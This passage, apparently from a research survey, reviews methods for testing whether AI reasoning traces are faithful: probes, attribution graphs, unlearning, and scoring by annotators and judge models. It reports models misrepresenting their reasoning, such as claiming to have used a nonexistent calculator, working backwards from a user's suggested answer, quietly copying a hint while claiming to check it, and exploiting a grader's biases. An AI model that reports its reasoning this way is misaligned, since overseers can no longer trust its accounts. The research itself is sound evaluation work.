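balance = (shift from the trace − shift from the prompt) / (shift from the trace + shift from the prompt)

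A positive balance means that the mention in the trace influences the answer more than the prompt does, and a negative balance means the reverse. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the balance became increasingly negative, so the answer came to depend more on the prompt even when the model mentioned the guess. Three of the four training methods designed to discourage this shortcut kept the balance near or above zero.

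When the trace doesn't mention the cue, the checker can't test the cue's effect by editing the trace. The checker has to remove the colleague's note from the prompt and let the model reason from the beginning. If the model now taxes the original price and answers $68, the note had changed its answer.

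## Comparing the written reasoning with the model's internal computation

If the colleague's note changes the answer, it must do so through the model's internal computation, even when the trace never mentions the note. Researchers with access to the network can therefore look for the note's influence in the activations, which are the numbers the network calculates from a particular text. At each token, every layer produces a long list of these numbers and passes it to the next layer. The weights, by contrast, stay the same from one prompt to the next. When the model writes 60, something in the activations has made "60" the most probable continuation. But a single activation rarely has one clear meaning, so researchers need other methods to interpret them.

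### Probing for the final answer

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations. To train one, researchers have the model answer many multiple-choice questions, record the activations while it writes each trace, and label each recording with the option the model finally chose. The trained probe can then use the activations from an unfinished trace on a new question to estimate the probability that the model will choose each option. If the probe gives $66 a probability of 95% while the model is still writing that it needs to work out the discount, the text makes the answer look less settled than it is.

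Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to look for what they call performative reasoning, in which a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing this. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, a rechecked version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and on the harder GPQA Diamond. They trained the probes on MMLU questions and tested them on 528 others and on 157 from GPQA Diamond. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

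- The probe used the activations up to that point.
- In forced answering, which is early answering by another name, the model had to choose an option at that point.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and named the option the model had settled on. It could reply "N/A" if the text didn't show one, which gave it less reason to solve the question itself.

Probes that read one token at a time performed near chance, so the researchers used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far and combine the activations using those weights. They trained one probe for each layer and reported the best probe's results.

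On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, well before the monitor could. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues quantified this contrast by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. The table gives the average difference between each internal method and the monitor.

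| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A score near 0 means that the text becomes informative about as fast as the activations do. One can still be more informative than the other, because a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also score 0. GPT-OSS-120B's score on GPQA Diamond is well above 0, so the text can become informative more slowly than the activations even on harder questions.

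In one MMLU trace, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in option B was over 90% before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. In another trace, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe's confidence reached 90% for an answer based on Python 2 rules. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both its written reasoning and the probe's prediction changed.

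Reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks were more common in traces where the probe was less confident. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces contained 0.020 such events per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Visible doubt therefore seems to reflect real uncertainty, at least on average. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between changes in the text and changes in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't assume that a particular "wait" marks the point where the model changed its answer.

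### Why a readable answer may not be the one the model uses

A probe learns to use whatever predicts its label. Suppose researchers train one on jacket questions that all include a colleague's note that is nearly always right. The probe can succeed by reading the note's figure, which is in the activations because it is in the prompt. It will then predict $66 before the model writes anything, even if the model ignores the note and calculates the answer itself.

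MMLU questions contain no such notes, but the model's activations may still encode a first guess, such as the option most strongly associated with the words in the question. On easy questions, this guess will usually match the final answer even if the model doesn't rely on it.

Forced answering is a useful check because the model itself produces the answer. As with any early answering test, though, the model might still use the written steps when they are there. Boppana and colleagues only read the activations. To find out whether the model uses the signal the probe reads, researchers would have to alter that signal and see whether the answer changes.

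Much of the text was unnecessary for accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces once the probe was 95% confident, and taking the probe's answer, saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. This is a good reason to shorten traces, but a step that is unnecessary for accuracy can still affect the answer. "Performative" may be too strong a word for some of these traces. The probes were well calibrated, so an answer with 90% confidence will be wrong about one time in ten, and it makes sense for the model to check the other options.

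### Tracing a computation through the network

Circuit tracing aims to show how the model gets from the prompt to the answer, not just what information is present along the way. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is the research behind Anthropic's finding that the model's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong. The method has four stages:

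1. Train a replacement for part of the network. A neuron often has several unrelated functions, so the replacement uses 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as "Texas" or "ends in 6".
2. Run the prompt and calculate how strongly the active features affect one another and the next token. The result is an attribution graph.
3. Remove the parts of the graph that contribute little, then group and label related features by hand.
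4. Suppress or replace a group of features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains a path through "Texas". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, and another determines that its last digit is 5. The researchers found the same features when they traced the answer in the conversation where the model later said it had carried the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to add and to explain addition through different processes, and that its explanations imitate those in its training data.

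They also traced individual steps in the model's written reasoning. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. A harder problem required it to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly, and multiply the result by 5. In one run it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another run, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. The true cosine is about 0.755 with the angle in radians.

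Several tests supported this account. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's output away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model consistently wrote steps that led to the new answer. In the square root problem, by contrast, the model got 8 for the square root of 64 whatever the user suggested.

In the jacket example, the model would do the same if it took the $66 from the note, divided by 1.10 to get $60, and wrote "25% off $80 is $60." Each step would be correct, and an edit test might well indicate that the answer depended on the 60, but only the graph would show that the 60 had come from the note.

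These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs were far from complete. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly, so they couldn't rule out a hidden calculation in the run with the imaginary calculator. The method also doesn't explain the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, so it can show that the model used the suggested 4 but not why it attended to the suggestion.

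The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find in these examples, which an auditor often won't. They suggest looking for internal signs of unfaithfulness that recur across prompts and could be used to build an automatic classifier. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) cites a similar method by other researchers that looks for "circuit-guided internal-external discrepancy".

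### When an intervention changes the mechanism

The strongest evidence in circuit work comes from changing the activations. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found in *Schrödinger's CoT* that such experiments can alter the process they are meant to measure. They used GPT-OSS-20B and 256 traces that add two three-digit numbers in a fixed format, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546."

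The first test edited the model's written reasoning. After a change from "511 + 30" to "611 + 30", a model that used the written number should continue with 641. Across the steps tested, the model gave the number implied by the edit only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum from the written reasoning, it gave the original sum about half the time.

They then made the same kind of change inside the network, one layer at a time. For the addition of the tens, changes in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the implied number, while changes in earlier or later layers mostly left the original number. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect an inconsistency and the model then avoids the altered number. On this account, a change in the middle layers comes too late to be detected but early enough to affect the output.

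To test this, they edited the text again but forced the model to use attention patterns from unedited runs. The model then followed the altered number more often, which supports their explanation. A step may therefore matter in an ordinary run but lose its influence once a researcher changes it. In that case, an edit test would make the trace look less faithful than it was.

This evidence comes mainly from one small model doing simple sums, and the effect was weaker at most other steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found the opposite pattern on chains of invented names, where editing the text had more effect than changing the activations. A checker therefore can't use a fixed correction for the difference between the two methods.

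### Removing a step's knowledge from the weights

If a checker deletes a fact from a trace, the model may still have that fact in its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove it there. Suppose the question is which of four objects conducts electricity, and the model chooses a suit of armour. Its trace contains the sentences "A suit of armour is made of metal" and "Metals conduct electricity." The test then has five steps:

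1. Ask the question with and without a trace, and keep it only if the answers agree.
2. Split the trace into sentences.
3. Retrain the model for five rounds to make the content words of one sentence less probable, while keeping its output on sentences from other traces close to the original.
4. Ask the question again without a trace, and see whether the answer has changed.
5. Go back to the original model and repeat with the next sentence.

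*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which reuses the method, gives the quantity that the retraining minimises:

loss = λ₁ × (2/β) × E[log(1 + (π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^β)] + λ₂ × K

y is the sentence to be unlearned and x is the text before it. π_old and π_new are the probabilities of y under the original and retrained models, and E is an average. The ratio starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the sentence becomes less probable, which shrinks the first term. K grows if the model's output on the other sentences drifts. λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two aims, and β controls how the loss responds to the ratio.

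Tutek and colleagues calculate two scores:

hard score = 1 if unlearning any one sentence changes the answer, otherwise 0

soft score = p(original answer before unlearning) − p(original answer after unlearning)

If the probability of the suit of armour falls from 0.90 to 0.35 after the model unlearns "Metals conduct electricity," that sentence has a soft score of 0.55. The hard score for the whole trace is 1 if another object is now more probable.

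They also checked that the retraining worked as intended. It reduced the probability of the target sentences by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and questions. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, the model kept 94.8% to 99.5% of its answers, and its accuracy on MMLU hardly changed.

The researchers tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 250 questions from each of four datasets. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of traces with a hard score of 1. The second is the percentage of traces for which the answer changed after another model inserted a mistake, as in Lanham and colleagues' test.

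| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3-mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

In 12 of the 16 combinations, unlearning changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake did. Tutek and colleagues regard the hard score as a lower bound on faithfulness, because the answer may stay the same if the unlearning fails or the model can reach it another way. In some cases, the retrained model gave the same new answer with and without a trace. According to a judge model, the new traces supported a different answer from the old ones in 67% to 94% of these cases, so the reasoning often changed along with the answer.

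People were poor at identifying the sentences that mattered. Their ratings of how well each sentence supported the answer correlated at only 0.15 with the soft score.

The model answers without a trace both before and after the retraining, so the score shows only whether a direct answer depends on the knowledge in a sentence. It doesn't show whether the model used the written sentence when it had one. The test also excludes every question on which writing a trace changed the answer, including problems the model can solve only by writing out its reasoning. It is poorly suited to arithmetic like the jacket calculation, because calculation is harder to unlearn than facts.

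### Unlearning the wrong text

Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) object that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text also changes the score. If so, a changed answer doesn't prove that the model needed the knowledge in the sentence, because the retraining itself may have disturbed the model's response to the question.

Tutek and colleagues' own checks don't rule this out, because they measure side effects on other questions. Even small side effects can add up, since the hard score counts a change after any sentence. On StrategyQA, each round of unlearning left an average of 95.7% of LLaMA-3-8B's other answers unchanged. Traces have about five sentences, so if the side effects are independent, the chance that at least one round changes a given unrelated answer is 1 − 0.957^5, or about 20%, compared with a hard score of 31%. This comparison may be too harsh, because some of the other questions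 may have needed the unlearned fact, but it shows how much of a score could come from side effects.

Tutek and colleagues also found that the answer changed more often when the unlearning was more effective, with a correlation of 0.935. They take this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful. However, stronger retraining would probably also do more collateral damage, which could explain the correlation too.

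A better test would compare the effect of unlearning each sentence with the effect of unlearning unrelated text to the same degree, using the same question. If the answer changed in 40% of cases after the model unlearned the real sentence and 25% after it unlearned unrelated text, only the 15-point difference would be evidence about the sentence. Shuffled text is a less clear control because it contains the same content words, which the method targets, so unlearning it may remove some of the same knowledge. Without a comparison with unrelated text, the percentages in the table are not safe lower bounds.

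### Access, cost and coverage

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Causal strength | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Activations | Recording and labelling many traces; cheap to run afterwards | Weak unless researchers also alter the signal | Any point in a trace, but only the information the probe learned to read |
| Attribution graphs | Weights and activations | Training the replacement, then hours of expert work on a short prompt | Fairly strong if changes to the original model confirm the graph | One output token at a time, with useful results for about a quarter of prompts |
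| Unlearning | Weights, with permission to change them | Retraining the model separately for each sentence | Uncertain without a control for side effects | Questions with the same answer with and without a trace |

Outsiders who can access a model only through its provider cannot use any of the three methods. They have to rely on tests that need only text, such as Basu and Chakraborty's sentence-removal test.

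Length is a particular problem for attribution graphs. Boppana and colleagues point out that methods built around single tokens scale poorly to very long texts, and a modern reasoning trace may run to thousands of tokens. Probes scale much better and could be used to monitor every answer a model gives. A graph would reveal more about what caused one important answer, if the method works for that prompt.

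### Why a matching signal doesn't make a trace complete

Suppose researchers find the 60 in the activations at the moment the model writes it, and changing it to 56 changes the answer to $61.60. They would have good evidence that the model used the step written in the trace, but not that the trace includes everything that affected the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated. For instance, the Dallas graph contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the path through "Texas". If a model wrote "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin," its written reasoning would match one real path and leave out the other.

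A cause confirmed by experiment may still be minor. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features related to the grader's biases contributed to this answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". But their pathway was weak, and stronger ones came from features that were active in ordinary recipes. Written reasoning that mentioned only the grader would therefore have been correct but incomplete, because it would have omitted the main causes.

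None of these methods can show that a trace is complete, because that would require ruling out every other important influence. A probe for the final answer doesn't show why the model chose it. An attribution graph leaves part of the computation unexplained. Unlearning starts from the sentences in the trace, so it can't reveal an influence that the model never wrote down, such as the colleague's note.

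## Scoring individual traces with human annotators and model judges

Someone who has to act on one answer needs to judge the trace that came with it, often from the text alone. The hint test's acknowledgement rate describes a model's traces in general, while probes and attribution graphs require access to the network. The remaining option is to have people read and judge the trace, or to have a judge model do so far more cheaply.

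A judge model's verdicts mean little until someone has compared them with labels from another source. The usual procedure has four stages:

1. Write down a criterion for a faithful trace.
2. Have at least two people apply it to the same traces independently.
3. Settle their disagreements, and drop the traces on which they can't agree.
4. Give the judge model the same traces and measure how well it matches the labels. If it does well, use it on traces that nobody has labelled.

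### How FaithCoT-Bench labels a trace

Shen and colleagues followed this procedure for FaithCoT-Bench, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They took 100 questions each from test sets on logic, algebra and common misconceptions, and added 78 biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Four models that are now old (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered the questions and produced over 1,000 usable traces.

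The written instructions define a trace as faithful if it truthfully represents the model's reasoning, even if that reasoning contains errors. A trace can be unfaithful because its reasoning is post-hoc or because its steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer (a "spurious chain"). Annotators could also choose "uncertain".

Two specialists in language-model reasoning labelled the traces in three rounds. First, they labelled every trace independently, noting their confidence and the steps at fault. They then discussed the cases on which they disagreed or felt unsure, and drew up eight specific signs of unfaithfulness. The most frequent was step skipping, followed by selective explanation, in which the trace contains a long argument for the chosen option and very little about the others. Finally, they checked each other's labels against these signs and discarded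 the cases they still couldn't resolve.

The annotators' final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when two sets of labels are identical. But the annotators had already discussed these labels, and the figures leave out the cases they found hardest, so they don't show how often two people would independently reach the same verdict on a new trace.

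| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

Only the 605 traces in the first cell are both correct and faithful. Shen and colleagues put the other three groups at nearly 40% of the total, but they contain 578 of the 1,183 traces, or 49%. The researchers also call the correlation of 0.29 between correctness and faithfulness weak. That describes the coefficient fairly, but a wrong answer more than doubles the chance of an unfaithful label.

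The public version of the data has different counts. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* found 682 correct and faithful traces, 107 correct and unfaithful, 281 wrong and faithful, and 233 wrong and unfaithful. In this version, 69% of unfaithful traces have wrong answers, compared with 52% in the original paper. Until July 2026, the documentation also reversed the codes for correct and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two groups.

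### How closely eleven detectors matched the labels

Shen and colleagues compared eleven detectors, including two baselines (random guessing and a score for how fluent the text is), with the annotators' labels. The study reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged traces that the annotators had labelled unfaithful) and recall (the share of traces labelled unfaithful that the detector flagged).

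F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 30 of 100 traces are unfaithful, and a judge model flags 40 traces, 24 of them correctly. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.69, or 69 on the scale in the table. The averages give equal weight to each combination of model and question set.

| Detector | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10.1 | 46.8 | 32 |
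| Fluency (perplexity) | 5.7 | 55.8 | 37 |
| Adding mistakes | 15.4 | 66.7 | 45 |
| Shuffling the options | 14.3 | 59.3 | 34 |
| Removing steps | 13.2 | 66.7 | 36 |
| Early answering | 10.7 | 63.2 | 41 |
| Paraphrasing | 20.0 | 51.7 | 40 |
| Answer tracing | 30.8 | 76.2 | 47 |
| Information gain | 9.5 | 57.8 | 38 |
| Judge of single steps | 36.7 | 72.3 | 55 |
| Judge of the whole trace | 41.6 | 79.2 | 62 |

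Answer tracing tracks the probability of the final answer over the course of the trace, and information gain measures how much the question helps to predict the trace. Calculating these two measures and the fluency score requires the model's probabilities, so the researchers could use them only on Llama and Qwen.

The two judges clearly score highest on average. The whole-trace judge does better than the single-step judge, probably because the single-step judge penalises honest mistakes. Shen and colleagues say that judges typically score between 65 and 77, but that range is generous, since even the better judge scores below 60 in seven of its 16 combinations.

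F1 can also be misleading because it depends on how common unfaithful traces are. Answer tracing had an F1 of 76.2 on Llama's biology traces, the third-highest in the comparison, but its kappa with the annotators was only 0.05. Most of those traces were unfaithful, so a detector that flagged nearly every trace would get a high F1.

This affects the benchmark's conclusion that stronger models write more deceptively plausible reasoning. The researchers infer this from the whole-trace judge's average F1, which falls from 74 on Llama's traces to 47 on Gemini's. But the average for random guessing also falls, from 40 to 23, because the annotators found fewer unfaithful traces from the stronger models. On the logic questions, the judge's F1 was lower for GPT-4o-mini than for Llama (71.2 against 77.7), yet its kappa was higher (0.59 against 0.46). The judge's kappa was lowest for Gemini, at 0.30,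 so some of the decline may be real, but F1 exaggerates it.

### What agreement with the labels means

The two annotators could not see what had produced an answer, so they relied on signs in the text. A judge model that reads the whole trace has the same text, and the benchmark's appendix shows that its prompt contains nearly the same definitions as the annotators' instructions. A high F1 therefore means that a judge model reads traces much as the two annotators did, and it is only as informative about faithfulness as their reading was. An edit test measures something else, so it is at a disadvantage when scored against their labels.

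The jacket trace whose steps are correct but whose answer was copied from the colleague's note contains no sign of unfaithfulness. Annotators and the judge would both label it faithful, and the benchmark would count their agreement as a success.

Some of the published examples show that "unfaithful" labels can also be uncertain. In one, a model had to say what "coma" originally stood for. In its trace, the model derived the word from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it had never stood for a phrase, and chose the correct option. The annotators labelled the trace unfaithful for "overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation", but it's hard to see what earlier reasoning the model overturned. They labelled another trace unfaithful because it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", which may be right, but nobody tested it.

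Another problem is that more than half of the unfaithful labels may partly measure validity. Spurious chains make up 57.71% of the unfaithful cases, and their signs include skipped steps, irrelevant justifications and nonsensical algebra, which are all faults in the argument. Under the instructions, errors don't make a trace unfaithful, but the jacket trace with the $24 discount and the cancelling errors would probably be labelled a spurious chain even if the model had really reasoned that way.

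The labels may also reflect whether the answer was right. The annotators plausibly knew which answers were wrong, and if so, that may have made some traces look unfaithful to them. *Two Regimes* measures the link with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfaithful trace above a random faithful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking traces only by whether the answer was wrong would give 0.70. GPT-4o-mini, as a judge that never saw the correct answers, scored 0.78. It scored 0.83 among traces with correct answers but only 0.68 among those with wrong ones, where most of the unfaithful labels are. Both scores are better than chance, so the judge must have picked up something besides correctness.

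The benchmark's step-removal score did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.35, because answers depended less on the written steps in traces that annotators had labelled faithful. Redundant steps are a plausible explanation. The same reversal appeared in a separate set of traces labelled by whether a hint changed the answer, which is some evidence against blaming the annotators' labels. But the traces that counted as genuine in that set all came from problems the model could solve without help, which would itself produce a reversal.

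Good results with one judge don't carry over to another. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a different judge on FaithCoT-Bench. In their experiments with Qwen3, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces) ranged from 0.67 on algebra to 0.44 on biology, which is worse than guessing.

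Judges also seem to have trouble noticing what is missing. *C2-Faith* (2026) deleted steps from traces and found that judge models systematically overestimated how complete the remaining traces were. A judge may therefore fail to notice that a trace leaves out a decisive cue, although it can look for the cue if told what it is.

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) note that most detectors rely on the visible text, and propose comparing that text with the model's internal computation. But they evaluate their method against the FaithCoT-Bench labels, so its score still measures agreement with people who read only the text.

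### Three scorers and the same traces

A judge has an easier task if the tester knows what to look for. In a hint test, the scorer only has to decide whether the trace acknowledges a particular hint, and one might expect different scorers to agree. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, which Young published in March 2026, shows that they don't. Young took the 10,276 influenced cases from *Lie to Me* and scored them in three ways:

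- A pattern search looked for phrases such as "professor believes" or "previous conversation", using 38 patterns. Any match counted as faithful.
- A pipeline accepted every trace that matched a pattern and sent the others to three judge models, which decided by majority vote.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged every trace by itself.

The table shows the percentage of traces each scorer classified as faithful, for five of the 12 models and for all 12 together.

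| Model | Pattern search | Pipeline | Sonnet 4 | Rank, pipeline | Rank, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 | 4 | 5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 9 | 3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 | 12 | 12 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 | | |

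The pipeline ranks Qwen3.5-27B first for faithfulness, but Sonnet 4 ranks it seventh, so a developer looking for the model with the most faithful traces could choose differently depending on the judge. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from ninth in the pipeline's ranking to third in Sonnet 4's. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, but with only 12 models the confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90, so the degree of agreement is uncertain.

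The 74.4% total for the pattern search is less reliable than the other two because it conflicts with the pattern search results that Young reports by type of hint, which average about 82% when weighted by the number of cases. If the higher figure is correct, the three judge models in the pipeline added less than one percentage point.

### Measuring the disagreement

The scorers disagreed most about hints that gave a Stanford professor's opinion. These are the verdicts on all 2,034 such cases:

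| | Sonnet 4: faithful | Sonnet 4: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: faithful | 1,095 | 883 |
| Pipeline: unfaithful | 2 | 54 |

The two scorers gave the same verdict in 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 cases, or 56.5%. To see how much of this is more than chance, Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that two unrelated scorers would reach if they accepted traces at the same rates:

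κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The pipeline accepted 1,978 traces (97.2%) and Sonnet 4 accepted 1,097 (53.9%). Two unrelated scorers with these rates would both accept a trace 0.972 × 0.539 = 52.4% of the time, and both reject it 0.028 × 0.461 = 1.3% of the time. So p_e is 0.537, and

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

Sonnet 4 and the pipeline disagree almost entirely because Sonnet 4 is stricter. Of the 1,097 traces that Sonnet 4 accepted, the pipeline accepted all but two. Kappa is low because the pipeline accepted nearly every trace and Sonnet 4 accepted only about half. With these acceptance rates, kappa cannot exceed about 0.064.

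McNemar's test checks whether one scorer is stricter than the other. It uses only the cases on which they disagree, here b = 883 in one direction and c = 2 in the other. If the scorers were equally strict, each would be the more generous one in about half of these cases, so b and c would be similar.

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 881² / 885 ≈ 877

Under equal strictness, a value above 10.8 would occur less than once in a thousand tests, so chance can't explain 877.

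The two statistics measure different things, and a tester should report both. For hints about what the automated grader expected, the scorers gave different verdicts on 543 of 2,829 traces, split 313 to 230. Kappa was 0.42, which is moderate, and McNemar's statistic was 12.7. The scorers' overall rates differed by only 2.9 percentage points, so someone who compared only those rates would have missed most of the disagreement. Neither statistic shows which scorer is right, and Young had no human labels to help settle it.

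### Mention and reliance

The scorers disagree because they apply different criteria. The pattern search checks whether the trace mentions the hint. Young's prompt tells Sonnet 4 to judge whether the trace relies on the hint, and to answer no if the evaluated model mentions the hint only to dismiss it or to verify it independently.

Suppose the colleague's note gives the jacket's price as $68, and the model switches from $66 to $68. Its trace might contain any of the following:

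| What the trace contains | Mentions the note? | Reports relying on it? |
|---|---|---|
| "My colleague got $68, so I'll go with that." | Yes | Yes |
| "My colleague got $68. Let me check: 25% off and 10% on makes 15% off, which is $68." | Yes | No |
| "25% off and 10% on makes 15% off, which is $68." | No | No |

The scorers disagree on the middle row. Young regards both readings as defensible, and which is better depends on the purpose. A mention is enough for a supervisor who wants to know that the note was there and might have influenced the answer, but not for someone who wants an accurate account of why the model chose $68. Without the note the model answered $66, so its claim to have checked the figure independently is probably misleading, and the stricter scorer is right to reject it.

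The pipeline mixes the two questions. Its judge models received the same prompt about reliance as Sonnet 4, but they saw only the traces that matched no pattern. A trace could therefore pass either because it mentioned the hint or because the judges thought it relied on the hint, so the 82.6% doesn't measure either one separately.

The judge is sometimes more lenient than the pipeline. For hints hidden in the question's metadata, the judge, Sonnet 4, accepted 69.9% of traces and the pipeline accepted 60.4%. In Young's illustration, a model writes that an answer fits "the expected format". The patterns don't match this wording, but the judge counts it as an indirect reference to the answer key. That reading seems generous, because a model could write the same words about a question with no hint.

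Young opens the paper by comparing DeepSeek-R1's rates of 74.8% and 94.8% with Chen and colleagues' 39%. Only the first two are comparable, because they come from two scorers rating the same traces. The 39% comes from different hints and a different judge prompt, and it includes a correction for chance. Young's 74.8% also depends on the averaging method. It gives more weight to hint types that changed more answers, and it falls to 66.6% if all five types count equally. The 20-point gap between the two scorers is good evidence that the choice of scorer matters, but the gap between 39% and either figure has too many possible causes to attribute it to the scorer.

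### What a tester must fix and disclose

A tester should settle the criterion before scoring any traces, and publish it in the exact words given to the annotators or the model judge. The criterion must specify whether mentioning an influence on the answer is enough for a trace to count as faithful, and whether faulty logic counts against faithfulness. If people label the traces, the tester should also report whether the annotators knew the correct answers and how well they agreed before discussing their labels.

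The full prompt matters because small details can change the task. Young's prompt tells the judge which answer the hint pointed to and that the model switched to it. A judge of ordinary traces would not have this information, so it could perform much worse. A tester who tries several prompts and keeps the one that best matches the labels will also overestimate how well that prompt works on new traces. *Two Regimes* avoids this by using a single prompt that the researchers wrote before seeing any output.

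Reports should give the judge's exact version and evidence that it works. Agreement with other judge models is weak evidence, since they may share a criterion and miss the same things. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to score whether a trace agrees with its answer. The researchers checked o3 against other judges on 16 outputs, found kappas of 0.752 and 0.649, and added a small manual check. With 16 outputs, one changed verdict moves the raw agreement by about six percentage points.

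Judges may see only part of a trace, which is easy to overlook. Young gave the three judge models in the pipeline at most 4,000 characters of each trace and Sonnet 4 at most 8,000, cutting the middle out of longer traces. The median trace from OLMo-3-7B-Think had 3,818 tokens, or roughly 15,000 characters, so the three judges would have seen about a quarter of it and Sonnet 4 about half. If the model acknowledged the hint only in the removed part, the judges would have had to call the trace unfaithful.

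Finally, the tester must decide how to handle ambiguous traces. FaithCoT-Bench discards those its annotators couldn't resolve, which makes its test easier than real use, where they still need a verdict. Young's judges had to answer yes or no. Suppose a judge with an "uncertain" option labels 60 traces faithful, 20 unfaithful and 20 uncertain. The rate of faithful traces is 75% if the tester drops the uncertain ones, 60% if they count as unfaithful and 80% if they count as faithful. Reporting all three counts lets readers work out whichever rate they need.

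## Checking in natural language whether each step follows

A person or a judge model can usually check validity from the text alone because validity, unlike faithfulness, doesn't depend on what produced the answer. Either can do this in ordinary language, including in subjects where no program can check the steps.

### Finding the first error

The usual procedure has four parts:

1. Split the trace into steps that each make one claim.
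2. List the premises that each step uses. They may come from the question, from earlier steps or from general knowledge.
3. Ask whether the step follows from those premises, assuming that the earlier steps are correct.
4. Report the first step that doesn't follow, or report that every step does.

*QED* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that write and check mathematical proofs, and its verifier follows a similar routine. For each claim, the verifier quotes the justification, lists what the claim depends on, checks the logic and the calculations, and gives a verdict of pass, fail or uncertain.

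The jacket trace with the cancelling errors reads "25% of $80 is $24, which leaves $56. Adding 10 for tax gives $66." These two sentences make four claims.

| Claim | Premises | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of $80 is $24 | The price and the discount | No, it is $20 |
| The reduced price is $56 | The price and the $24 | Yes |
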